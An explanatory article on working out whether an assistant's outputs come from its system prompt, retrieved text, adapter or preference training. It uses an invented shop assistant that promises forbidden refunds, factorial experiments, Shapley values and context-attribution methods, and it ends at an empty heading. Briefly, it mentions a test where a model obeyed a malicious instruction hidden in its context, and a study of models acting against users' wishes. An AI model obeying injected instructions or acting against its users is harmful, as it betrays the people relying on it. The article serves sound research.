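# Attributing a deployed language model's behaviour to prompting, retrieval, adapter tuning and preference training

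## The four ways a deployment shapes a model, and what it means for one to cause an output

Attributing a deployed language model's behaviour means working out which part of its set-up accounts for something it wrote, or for how often it writes such things. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that build assistants on one seldom use it in its original state, so several people may have helped shape any reply, including a strange or costly one: the developer who trained the model on judgements of good replies, an engineer who tuned it on the company's own records, whoever maintains the documents it draws on, and whoever wrote its standing instructions.

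### How a deployment is built

The model works one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the loop. The network maps the text so far to a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one token at random from that distribution, the program appends it, and the loop repeats until the draw produces a special end marker. Write x for the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it answers, and w₁, …, wₜ₋₁ for the tokens it has already generated. The probability that the next token is v is then

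P(wₜ = v | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) = exp(zₜ(v)) / Σᵤ exp(zₜ(u)),

where zₜ(v) is the score, or logit, that the network computes for v. The logits depend on the text so far and on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who wants to shape the model's behaviour has to change one or the other, or else interfere with the computation while it runs.

Pretraining comes first. It fits the weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such model was built in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of the process. The base model comes in two sizes. It was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion more, selected to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge. The next stage taught it to handle long documents,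 using 50 billion tokens for the smaller size and 100 billion for the larger. The remaining stages were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and, finally, reinforcement learning.

Preference training adjusts the model's weights using judgements of which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a scoring model to the judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate scoring model.

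A deployer who wants the model to write like its own staff will often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, most commonly by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and learn a correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, the rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. The saving is large: for GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

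Retrieval and the system prompt do not change any of the model's weights. Retrieval (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) fetches documents relevant to the customer's question and inserts them in the context. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the deployer places before the customer's messages. Camargo (2026) makes the same distinction in a table of steering methods in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*: RLHF and DPO change the weights, while hidden prompts and retrieved passages do not, but take up space in the context and can leave traces in the text. These four interventions (preference training, adapter, retrieval and system prompt), together with settings such as the sampling method, make up the model's configuration.

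### What an investigator can switch off

How cleanly we can remove an intervention depends on where it acts. Removing a system prompt or a retrieved page only requires deleting the text and rerunning the model.

An adapter is almost as easy to remove, so long as the server keeps it unmerged, with B and A stored apart from W. For each input h, the server computes Wh and (α/r)BAh and adds them. Leaving out the second term restores exactly the model that existed before the adapter. Hugging Face's documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* gives one command to disable all attached adapters and another to re-enable them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that a single server can also hold many adapters over one unchanged set of weights. Runs with and without an adapter can therefore go side by side.

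However, some deployers merge the adapter, adding its correction into W to save time on every request. Hu and colleagues recover W by subtracting the correction, which works if somebody kept B and A, although rounding may leave small differences. The Hugging Face library also lets a deployer retrain some layers in full alongside the adapter, and those layers must also be restored to their old values.

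Ordinary preference training leaves no separate component to remove. Each update overwrites the weights left by the previous one, so nobody can tell from a finished weight how much of it came from each stage. The only way to undo the training is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved before preference training began. Outsiders often don't have one. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model comparable to Olmo 3, has no released base model, whereas anyone can download the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

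Reverting to an earlier checkpoint may remove more than preference training. If the only earlier copy is the base model, the supervised fine-tuning is lost too. And if the deployer fitted an adapter to the preference-trained weights, attaching it to older weights makes a combination that nobody trained. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead define a training stage's effect as the difference between the real model and one trained without that stage's updates but with all the later ones. This seems closer to what people mean when they ask what a stage contributed. Observing this effect directly requires retraining, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it.

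Adapters and preference training differ fundamentally in how the changes to the model are stored. PyTorch's *disable_adapter*, a documentation page for another common library, describes a form of DPO in which the same model is the one in training when the adapter is on and the reference model when it is off. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. A developer who did preference training with an adapter and kept the adapter separate could remove the training's effect exactly by switching the adapter off.

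### A shop assistant that promises refunds

In an invented example, an online shop's assistant promises refunds that the shop's policy forbids. The shop's manager wrote a system prompt instructing the assistant to satisfy the customer. Retrieval returns an outdated policy page with more generous terms. The shop's contractor trained the adapter on old support chats in which staff granted refunds under those terms. The underlying model's developer trained it towards answers that people rate highly, which may well include promised refunds.

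Something similar happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case. A grieving customer read in a reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that travellers could apply for bereavement fares retroactively. Airline employees later explained that Air Canada did not permit this.

The shop can't tell from its assistant's reply which intervention was at work, because each of these accounts predicts the same words. Camargo proves a version of this point for direct manipulation of logits. Let P be a model's distribution over the next token and Q any other distribution that gives no weight to tokens P rules out. If log(Q/P) is added to each logit before sampling, the system serves exactly Q. A user who sees only outputs can't distinguish it from a different model whose weights produce Q without the adjustment. Camargo extends the conclusion to prompts and retrieval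 by analogy, which is a weaker argument because there may be no prompt that reproduces a given distribution. But the shop is better placed than Camargo's outside auditor, because it can change one part of its own configuration and run the assistant again.

### Four questions about one reply

Someone who asks what caused the reply may want to know why the model gave this particular reply, why it gives similar replies as often as it does, what change would stop them, or who should be held responsible for them. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

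Whether something caused a particular output is a separate question from how much it changes the rate of such outputs, though Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, note that work on statistical causality rarely distinguishes the two. They give the example of a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it did so in the individual cases before the court. The judge thought the general claim arguable only for the highest dose and found the individual claims unproven. For the shop, the general question is how much the outdated page raises the rate of forbidden promises. An investigator can answer it by running the same contexts many times with and without the page and counting the forbidden promises under each condition.

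The individual question calls for what courts call the "but for" test: would this reply have promised a refund but for the outdated page? Rates constrain the answer without fixing it. If the promise appears at rate p₁ with the page and p₀ without, Dawid and Musio's bounds on the probability that the page was a but-for cause of a given promise are

max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

If a page triples the rate, the probability that it was a but-for cause of any one promise is therefore at least two thirds. When p₀ and p₁ add up to less than one, as they will for any uncommon output, the upper bound is 1, and rerunning the same two conditions more times does not lower it. The bounds assume that the individual case resembles those used to estimate the rates. That is a bold assumption for patients, but an investigator can give a language model exactly the same context and weights.

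The remaining uncertainty comes from random sampling. To learn what the reply would have been without the page, one has to remove the page from the context and also keep the sampler's random draws the same. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that names blue as its favourite colour. If one replaces "blue" with "purple" partway through the reply and lets the model continue, the rest may differ because of the new word or only because of new random draws. Reusing the random seed does not help here, because the rerun starts partway through the reply and its draws no longer line up with the original ones.

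Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) raise a further difficulty in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Two sampling mechanisms can produce the same probabilities under every intervention but differ in what a particular string would have become, so researchers have to assume a mechanism. Both teams choose one that adds independent random noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each logit and takes the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities, and changing the configuration while holding the noise fixed gives one definite alternative reply. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator as the model writes, while Ravfogel and colleagues infer the likely noise from the finished text.

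The choice matters because, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that actually occurred, which biases the verdict towards "it would have happened anyway". Unlike a rate, a verdict on a single reply therefore depends partly on a convention about noise. The exception is a deployment whose sampler always picks the most likely token, where a single rerun more or less answers the but-for question.

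Deciding how to stop the promises means comparing future configurations, and the best remedy may have little to do with what caused them. A sentence in the system prompt stating the current policy might suppress a habit that came from the adapter. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, warns health planners against imagining an outcome simply gone, because any real means of removing it has effects of its own. Persuading a man never to smoke and curing his lung tumour would both prevent his death from lung cancer, but the cure would not undo the damage smoking did to his arteries. Similarly, a filter that blocked every mention of refunds would stop the forbidden promises, but it would also block the refund promises the shop is obliged to keep.

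Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had written. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. By that reasoning, the shop is responsible to its customer for the promise, whichever intervention produced it. Whether the shop can recover the money from the contractor who trained the adapter depends on their contract as well as on what caused the promise.

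### An effect needs a named alternative

Greenland defines the effect of one action rather than another as a numerical contrast, such as a difference or a ratio, between the outcomes that would follow each. For the shop, let Y(s, d, a, p) be the probability of a forbidden promise under system prompt s, retrieved documents d, adapter a and preference training p. The effect of prompt s₁ rather than s₀ is then

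Y(s₁, d, a, p) − Y(s₀, d, a, p).

At most one of these configurations was in force when the customer wrote in. The other is counterfactual, and "the effect of the prompt" is undefined until someone specifies that configuration. Greenland gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs a day.

The shop could compare its prompt with no prompt, with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", or with one that orders strict adherence to the refund policy. The instruction to satisfy the customer probably leads to a higher rate of forbidden promises than the strict prompt would, but it might, without contradiction, lead to a lower rate than a prompt that ordered the assistant never to lose a sale. A manager deciding whether to rewrite the prompt needs to compare it with the rewrite, while someone judging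 whether the manager's wording was careless might prefer to compare it with the default.

Having no prompt is not a neutral baseline either, because deleting the prompt is a much bigger change for a base model than for one tuned to follow instructions. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that base models typically need careful prompting to perform a task at all, while instruction-tuned models do not.

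The alternatives to the other interventions need to be chosen with the same care. The alternative to the outdated page could be an empty slot or today's page, and the results may be quite different. With an empty slot, the model might still make the promise because the adapter was trained on old support chats, whereas today's page would give the model the correct rule. The alternative to the current adapter could be no adapter, or one the contractor trained on recent chats. For preference training, the comparison could be the base model, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, or a model trained on different judgements.

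Epidemiologists disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses an argument by Hernán and Taubman that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may change mortality by different amounts. The paper objects that such a rule would stop researchers from treating obesity, or any other state, as a cause. This disagreement doesn't affect the shop's four interventions, because each is something a person did and could have done differently. It does matter when an investigator attributes an output to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A developer could reduce sycophancy with new preference data, and a deployer could reduce it with a blunter prompt, but there is no reason to expect both changes to reduce refund promises by the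 same amount.

The definition also holds everything else fixed, so the effect of the prompt above is specific to a shop with an outdated policy page and an adapter trained on old chats. With a current page in the context, the same change of prompt might make no difference.

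## How credit is divided when several interventions act at once

If the effect of the shop's prompt depends on the page and the adapter, there is more than one reasonable way to measure the prompt's contribution. An investigator might estimate the prompt's effect by itself, what would change if the shop deleted it now, or its fair share of the joint effect. These figures can differ widely even when everyone agrees on the data.

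### Sixteen versions of the assistant

Suppose the shop runs a large set of customer questions about refunds through every combination of its four interventions and counts the replies that contain a forbidden promise. P is the line in the system prompt telling the assistant to satisfy the customer, R is the outdated policy page, A is the adapter and D is the developer's preference training. The shop switches off P, R or A by removing it. To switch off D, it uses the developer's checkpoint from just before preference training, and the contractor trains a new adapter for that checkpoint on the same old chats.

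Four on/off interventions give 2⁴ = 16 configurations, and testing all of them is a full factorial experiment. The rates of forbidden promises below are invented and given in percent.

| | Neither A nor D | D only | A only | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither P nor R | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| P only | 5 | 3 | 35 | 25 |
| R only | 7 | 5 | 29 | 19 |
| P and R | 10 | 8 | 52 | 42 |

The deployed assistant, in the bottom right corner, has a rate of 42%. With all four interventions off, the rate is 2%, so together they account for a rise of 40 percentage points.

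N is the set of all four interventions, and v(S) is the rate when the interventions in the set S are on and the rest are off. Here v(∅) = 2, v({P, A}) = 35 and v(N) = 42. Turning an intervention "off" could also mean replacing it with a substitute. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested all 16 combinations of four modules of an AI agent by swapping each module between a stronger model and a fixed weaker one. The formulas below work either way.

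### Adding one and removing one

The add-one effect of an intervention i is the change it makes when nothing else is on:

v({i}) − v(∅).

The leave-one-out effect is the change in behaviour when the shop removes i from the full configuration and keeps everything else. With the sign chosen so that a positive number means i raises the rate, it is

v(N) − v(N without i).

The prompt line's add-one effect is 5 − 2 = 3 points, and its leave-one-out effect is 42 − 19 = 23 points. The other interventions show the same kind of gap.

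| | Add-one effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (prompt line) | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| R (outdated page) | 5 | 17 | 11 |
| A (adapter) | 10 | 34 | 22 |
| D (preference training) | −2 | −10 | −6 |
| Sum | 16 | 64 | 40 |

Neither of the first two columns adds up to the 40-point rise that needs explaining. Testing the interventions one at a time on a bare model accounts for less than half of the rise, while removing them one at a time from the deployed assistant gives effects that total 64 points. The totals differ from 40 because some of the interventions change each other's effects.

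In the table of rates, the prompt line adds 3 points in each of the four comparisons without the adapter and 23 points in each of the four with it. The line tells the model to satisfy the customer, which makes much more difference once the model has learned from old chats to grant refunds. The main effect of a factor in a factorial experiment is its average effect over all settings of the other factors, here (4 × 3 + 4 × 23)/8 = 13 points. However, the prompt line does not add 13 points in any configuration the shop could run.

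### The part that belongs to a combination

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. For the prompt line and the adapter, with R and D off, it is

v({P, A}) − v({P}) − v({A}) + v(∅) = 35 − 5 − 12 + 2 = 20 points.

The Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, extends this to combinations of any size. The dividend w(S) is whatever the combination S produces beyond the dividends of all the smaller combinations inside it. As a formula,

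w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of interventions in S. The alternating signs subtract what smaller combinations already explain and put back whatever that subtracts twice. A single intervention's dividend is its add-one effect, and a pair's is the interaction above.

In the shop's table only seven combinations have a dividend other than zero, apart from the baseline of 2:

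- P 3, R 5, A 10 and D −2;
- P with A 20, R with A 12, and A with D −8.

Every pair of interventions that interacts includes the adapter. The adapter amplifies the effects of both the prompt line and the outdated page, while preference training suppresses some of the adapter's effect. The prompt line and the page do not interact on this scale. No combination of three or four interventions has a dividend either, but the figures were invented to keep the example simple, and real data may differ.

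Dividends always add up to the value of the whole set, v(N). *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves this by summing the formula over every S, which cancels every term except v(N). Here 2 + 16 + 24 = 42, where 2 is the value with no interventions, 16 is the total for single interventions and 24 is the total for pairs. The pairs also explain why the two columns did not add up to 40. The add-one effects leave out the pairs, so they total 16. The leave-one-out effects count each pair twice, because removing either member destroys the whole interaction, so they total 16 + 2 × 24 = 64.

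Real rates come from counts, so they carry sampling error, which affects some of these quantities far more than others. If each of the 16 rates had an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error would be about 2.8 points for a leave-one-out effect, which uses two rates, 4 for a pair's dividend, and 8 for the dividend of all four interventions, which adds and subtracts all 16 rates. A main effect averages over the whole table, so its standard error would be only 1 point. It is therefore much easier to show that the adapter matters than to show that three interventions together have an effect that no two of them produce. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found a three-way dividend of 0.175 among agent components, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352.

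### Averaging over every order

One way to make the credits add up to the total effect is to switch the interventions on one after another and credit each with the change it makes. The credits then always sum to 40 points, but the split depends on the order. In roughly the order in which the shop's assistant was built, preference training gets −2, the adapter 2, the page 17 and the prompt line 23. In the reverse order, the prompt line gets 3, the page 5, the adapter 42 and preference training −10. The adapter's credit therefore ranges from 2 to 42 points on the same data.

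The game theorist Lloyd Shapley's solution, from the early 1950s, was to average over all the possible orders, 24 of them for four interventions. The Shapley value of intervention i among n is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal effect of adding i to S, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With four interventions, the empty set and the full set of three others each have weight 1/4, and the six sets in between have weight 1/12 each. For the prompt line this gives

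3/4 + (3 + 23 + 3)/12 + (23 + 3 + 23)/12 + 23/4 = 13.

The Shapley value can be calculated more quickly from the dividends. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proves, following Harsanyi, that it divides each dividend equally among the members of the combination that produced it. The prompt line gets its own 3 points plus half of the 20 it produces with the adapter, for a total of 13. The page gets 5 + 6 = 11, the adapter gets 10 + 10 + 6 − 4 = 22, and preference training gets −2 − 4 = −6. The four shares add up to 40.

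In this example the Shapley value equals the main effect and lies halfway between the add-one and leave-one-out effects. That holds only because there are no interactions among three or more interventions. If a triple had a dividend, each member's Shapley value would include a third of it. Each member's main effect would include a quarter, leaving a quarter unassigned, and each leave-one-out effect would include the whole dividend, so it would be counted three times.

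### Whether the axioms suit a question of cause

People often prefer the Shapley value to other rules because it is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists them as efficiency, missingness, symmetry and linearity. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list was shorter because his version of efficiency already covered players who contribute nothing. He was asking what a player could expect to receive from a game, and conditions suited to that question may not suit a question about causes.

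Missingness transfers best. If adding intervention i never changes the rate, whatever else is on, then φᵢ = 0, and it would be odd to call such an intervention a cause. But a Shapley value of zero doesn't show that an intervention has no effect. An intervention that raised the rate by 10 points without the adapter and lowered it by 10 points with it would also have a value of zero, and an investigator who looked only at the value would miss it. Liu found similar reversals in agent components that hurt performance in a small combination and helped in a larger one.

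Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total change, Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅). Players dividing a sum of money need this, since they can't pay out more than they have, but causes don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a promise needed both the prompt line and the adapter, each was fully necessary for it. Requiring the contributions to sum to 100% is a choice to treat attribution as division. That may well be the right choice for an insurer, but the data don't require it.

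The symmetry condition gives the same value to any two interventions that make the same difference to every combination of the others. Together with the other conditions, it splits the 20 points from P and A into 10 and 10. I think this equal split is best understood as a convention. In the experiment, the rate rises by 20 points more when both are present than their separate effects would suggest, and no further run of the assistant could show how many of those points came from the prompt line. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar point about genes and environments. He argued that analysing causes that interact in every individual is a fundamentally different task from sorting individuals by which of two alternative causes was at work, and he blamed confusion between the two tasks for the "pseudo-question" of nature versus nurture.

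Linearity means that if v is the sum of two games, each intervention's value in v is the sum of its values in the two games, and that multiplying v by a constant multiplies the values by the same constant. The shop can therefore compute Shapley values separately for questions about shoes and questions about electronics, then average them in proportion to how often customers ask each kind. This is convenient but has little to do with causation. Linearity can be replaced by the requirement that each intervention's value depend only on its own marginal effects. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry. The requirement seems easier to defend for causes than linearity, because it means judging an intervention only by the differences it makes.

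Some philosophers doubt that there is a single quantity to measure. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) compares theories on which causation comes in degrees. On some, a cause counts for more the more necessary it was; on others, the closer it came to being sufficient. In the paper's example, lightning strikes a tree and starts a forest fire. Oxygen ranks higher on necessity, because there could have been no fire without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. Lightning ranks higher on sufficiency, because it came close to guaranteeing a fire, while oxygen is always present in forests and seldom leads to one.

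Leave-one-out effects roughly measure necessity, and add-one effects roughly measure sufficiency. Baron and colleagues argue that both are real and useful features, that different purposes call for different ones, and that there is no benefit in calling either one *the* degree of causation. The Shapley value combines them by averaging an intervention's effect over sets of the other interventions, from the empty set to the full one, but a weighted average of answers to different questions need not answer either question. The shop's manager wants to know what will happen if she deletes the line, so she should use 23 and ignore 13.

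### Percentage points and log-odds

All of these figures are in percentage points, and the size of an interaction depends on the scale used. The main alternative is the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. Adding effects on this scale multiplies the odds.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring effects in log-odds in *Propensity Inference*, their UK AI Security Institute study of what makes language models act against their users' wishes. Changes from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is much larger in relative terms. On the log-odds scale, changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% are all about the same size, because each roughly doubles the odds. The scale also accounts for the limits at 0% and 100%, which leave an intervention less room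 to lower a rate that is already low or raise one that is already high.

With the page and preference training off, the prompt line alone raises the rate from 2% to 5%, and the adapter alone raises it from 2% to 12%. Adding these increases of 3 and 10 percentage points to the starting rate gives a predicted rate of 15% when both are on. The observed rate is 35%. On the log-odds scale, adding the effects means multiplying the odds, by about 2.6 for the prompt line and about 6.7 for the adapter. Starting from odds of 2/98, this gives odds of about 0.35, or a rate of 26%. More than half of the apparent interaction therefore disappears with the change of scale. The remaining interaction is an odds ratio of about 1.5, which is the observed odds divided by the odds that the separate effects predict.

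Whether the page and the adapter reinforce each other depends on the scale. Adding their effects in percentage points predicts a rate of 17%, and the observed rate is 29%, so their combined effect is larger than predicted. Adding them in log-odds predicts 33%, so on that scale the combined effect is smaller than predicted. Similarly, the prompt line and the page do not interact in percentage points, but the odds ratio for their interaction is about 0.57. A report on whether two interventions interact is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

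Shapley values also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. With preference training off, the prompt line, page and adapter together raise the rate from 2% to 52%. Their Shapley values are 13, 11 and 26 in percentage points, and about 0.93, 0.98 and 2.06 in natural log-odds. The prompt line therefore gets more credit than the page in percentage points but slightly less in log-odds. Both sets of values satisfy every axiom, because the axioms determine only how to divide the value function v, which the analyst still has to choose.

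Preference training had to be left out of that calculation because the rate with preference training alone is 0%, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Zero rates are common when a behaviour is rare. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no unsanctioned acts for many pairings of a model with a test environment. They fit Bayesian models, which keep the estimates finite by starting from a prior distribution over the effects, but the answer may then come from the prior. They left 6 of their 23 models out of one comparison because the results would largely have reflected the choice of priors.

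### Repair, forecast and blame

For repair, the useful measure is the percentage-point change in how often the behaviour occurs, relative to the current configuration. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, trace this view to two 1980 papers, which argued that interaction in public health decisions means a departure from additive risk differences, insofar as costs depend on the number of cases. The same reasoning applies to a shop that pays for each forbidden promise. If 10,000 customers a month ask about refunds, deleting the prompt line would prevent about 2,300 promises a month, whatever the odds ratio.

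Leave-one-out effects give the exact result of a single repair. Removing the adapter would lower the rate from 42% to 8%, removing the prompt line to 19%, and removing the page to 25%. For two repairs at once, the shop has to measure the combination, because the individual effects don't simply add up. The leave-one-out effects of the prompt line and the adapter sum to 57 points, but removing both lowers the rate by only 37, to 5%. Removing the prompt line and the page lowers it to 2%, which is better than removing the adapter alone and costs almost nothing. The adapter has the largest Shapley value, so a manager who fixed only the top-ranked intervention would spend more and reduce the rate less.

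Adding effects in log-odds often forecasts an untested configuration better than adding them in percentage points. Suppose the shop had tested only the bare model and the prompt line, page and adapter separately, and wanted to predict the result of using all three. Adding percentage points predicts 20% and adding log-odds predicts 56%, while the observed rate is 52%. Some of that accuracy is luck, because adding log-odds predicts too low a rate for the prompt line with the adapter and too high a rate for the other two pairs, and these errors partly cancel.

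Järviniemi and colleagues make the same assumption on a larger scale. Their regression adds up the log-odds effects of 12 features of a scenario, with no interaction terms. In the few pairings of model and environment they checked, a version with some extra features explained on average about half of the variation that a perfect predictor could have explained, though this differed widely between pairings. Adding log-odds therefore gives a reasonable first guess for an untested configuration, but it is a poor substitute for testing it. The researchers also use a Shapley value to divide the regression's explanatory power between two groups of features. This value measures how much each group helps to predict behaviour across the tested scenarios, so it would change if the researchers varied one group more widely, even if the model stayed the same.

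A division that adds up to the whole is most useful for assigning blame. If two fires merge and either alone would have burned the house down, neither was necessary, so the but-for test in law can excuse everybody. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that someone whose act was unnecessary may still have contributed. They suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark when one wrongdoer has paid the victim in full and wants the others to pay their shares. The shop would be in much the same position if it had honoured a promised refund and then asked the contractor for part of the money.

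That dispute is about a particular promise, and rates alone do not settle what caused it. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, deal with the equivalent problem for a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data they use, the risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking, 0.67% with asbestos and 4.51% with both. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents a cancer. Each case then belongs to one of a few types: the cancer needed both exposures, or either would have been enough, or only smoking mattered, or only asbestos did, or it would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe which type a given worker is. Luo and colleagues assign all the responsibility to a sole active cause, half each where both are active, and none where the cancer would have happened anyway.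 Averaged over the types, smoking's share is

(v₁₁ + v₁₀ − v₀₁ − v₀₀) / 2v₁₁,

where v₁₁ is the risk with both exposures, v₁₀ with smoking only, v₀₁ with asbestos only and v₀₀ with neither. This is the two-player Shapley value divided by the risk under both exposures. It comes to 52% for smoking and 46% for asbestos, with 3% left for the worker's background risk.

The formula gives an exact answer even though the data leave the mix of types uncertain. Cancers that needed both exposures could make up 67% to 79% of the cases. For each percentage point added to that group, the group for which either exposure was enough must also gain a point, and the smoking-only and asbestos-only groups must each lose one. These changes cancel out under the half-and-half rule.

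With the page and preference training left on, the shop's rate of forbidden promises is 5% with neither the prompt line nor the adapter, 8% with the prompt line alone, 19% with the adapter alone and 42% with both. For a given forbidden promise when both are on, the prompt line's share of responsibility is 13/42, or 31%, the adapter's is 57% and the background's is 12%. Under the same assumption, the probability that the prompt line was a but-for cause is 55%, and for the adapter it is 81%. These probabilities add up to 136% because both can be but-for causes of the same promise, so they can't be used as shares of responsibility.

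The assumption that neither factor ever prevents the outcome is plausible for asbestos but less so for prompts. An assistant told to satisfy the customer might sometimes ask a clarifying question where it would otherwise have made a promise. Preference training breaks the assumption because it lowers the outcome's rate. The half-and-half rule is also only one option, and which factor gets most of the responsibility depends on the rule chosen. Using the same data, Luo and colleagues assign asbestos 56% to 57% of the responsibility under a rule that is harder on employers, and smoking 61% to 62% under one that is harder on smokers.

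Fault may matter more than any of this. Baron and colleagues describe two directors of a bankrupt company, one who lost a million dollars through mild carelessness and one who lost a hundred thousand through gross negligence. They argue that it is reasonable to hold the second more liable because he was more negligent, without claiming that he was more of a cause. Similarly, a contractor who knew that the old chats reflected a cancelled policy is more at fault than a manager who wrote a vague but ordinary instruction, and a table of rates does not show this difference.

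A weighted Shapley value can bring fault into the calculation. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that it corresponds to the two steps recommended in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of tort law, which are to apportion by causation and then by responsibility. Each dividend is split in proportion to the weights instead of equally. If the adapter has a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1, the adapter takes 15 of the 20 points it produces with the prompt line, and its total rises from 22 to 28. But the same weights also assign the adapter 6 of the 8 points by which preference training holds it back, up from 4, so the contractor gets more credit for the developer's restraint because it is more at fault. A court or an arbitrator would probably want to apply the weights to the harmful combinations and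 keep the equal split for this one.

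## Experiments that vary the prompt and the retrieved text

To fill in the shop's table of rates, someone would have to run all sixteen versions of the assistant. Of the four interventions, the prompt line and the outdated page are the easiest to vary because both are only text. Researchers have edited such text to explain single answers and to measure how often a behaviour occurs.

### Removing passages at random

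The shop could find out which sentences in the context led to a particular promise by deleting some of them and checking whether the promise becomes less likely. A program can do this check without generating new replies. It gives the model the edited context followed by the original reply, reads off the probability of each token in that reply, and multiplies these to get the probability that the model would have written the same words.

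Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built *ContextCite* around this test. They split the context into pieces, usually sentences, and give each piece an even chance of staying in. A list of ones and zeros, v, records which pieces stay. The probability of the original reply given those pieces is f(v), and g(v) is the corresponding log-odds.

They repeat this for n random removals, with n between 32 and 256 in their experiments, and fit the linear formula b + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ to the results. The fit chooses b and the weights w to minimise

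(1/n) Σᵢ [g(vᵢ) − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ]² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first term measures how badly the formula fits. The second, the LASSO penalty, increases the total whenever a sentence gets a nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The weight wⱼ is the score of sentence j.

The penalty lets the method score more sentences than it makes runs, provided that only a few sentences matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both changed the log-odds by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

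With many runs and no penalty, wⱼ would be the sentence's average effect on the log-odds over all combinations of the other sentences. Those combinations lack about half the context on average, and the deployed assistant would never see most of them. The score may therefore differ from the effect of the shop deleting one sentence and keeping the rest.

ContextCite predicts the effects of fresh random removals well. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested it with Llama 3 8B and found rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.97 on questions about Wikipedia articles, 0.87 on questions that draw on several documents and 0.94 on news summaries. They add that this measure favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of removal. In a more independent test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious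 instruction in the context. When the model obeyed it, ContextCite gave the instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

For the shop, the main weakness is that f(v) is the probability of particular words. Deleting the outdated page might make "you have 60 days to claim a refund" very unlikely while the assistant still promises a refund in some other form. The page would then score highly even though the assistant would still make a forbidden promise without it. To detect this, the shop has to generate new replies without the page and check them for such promises.

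### Removing one sentence at a time

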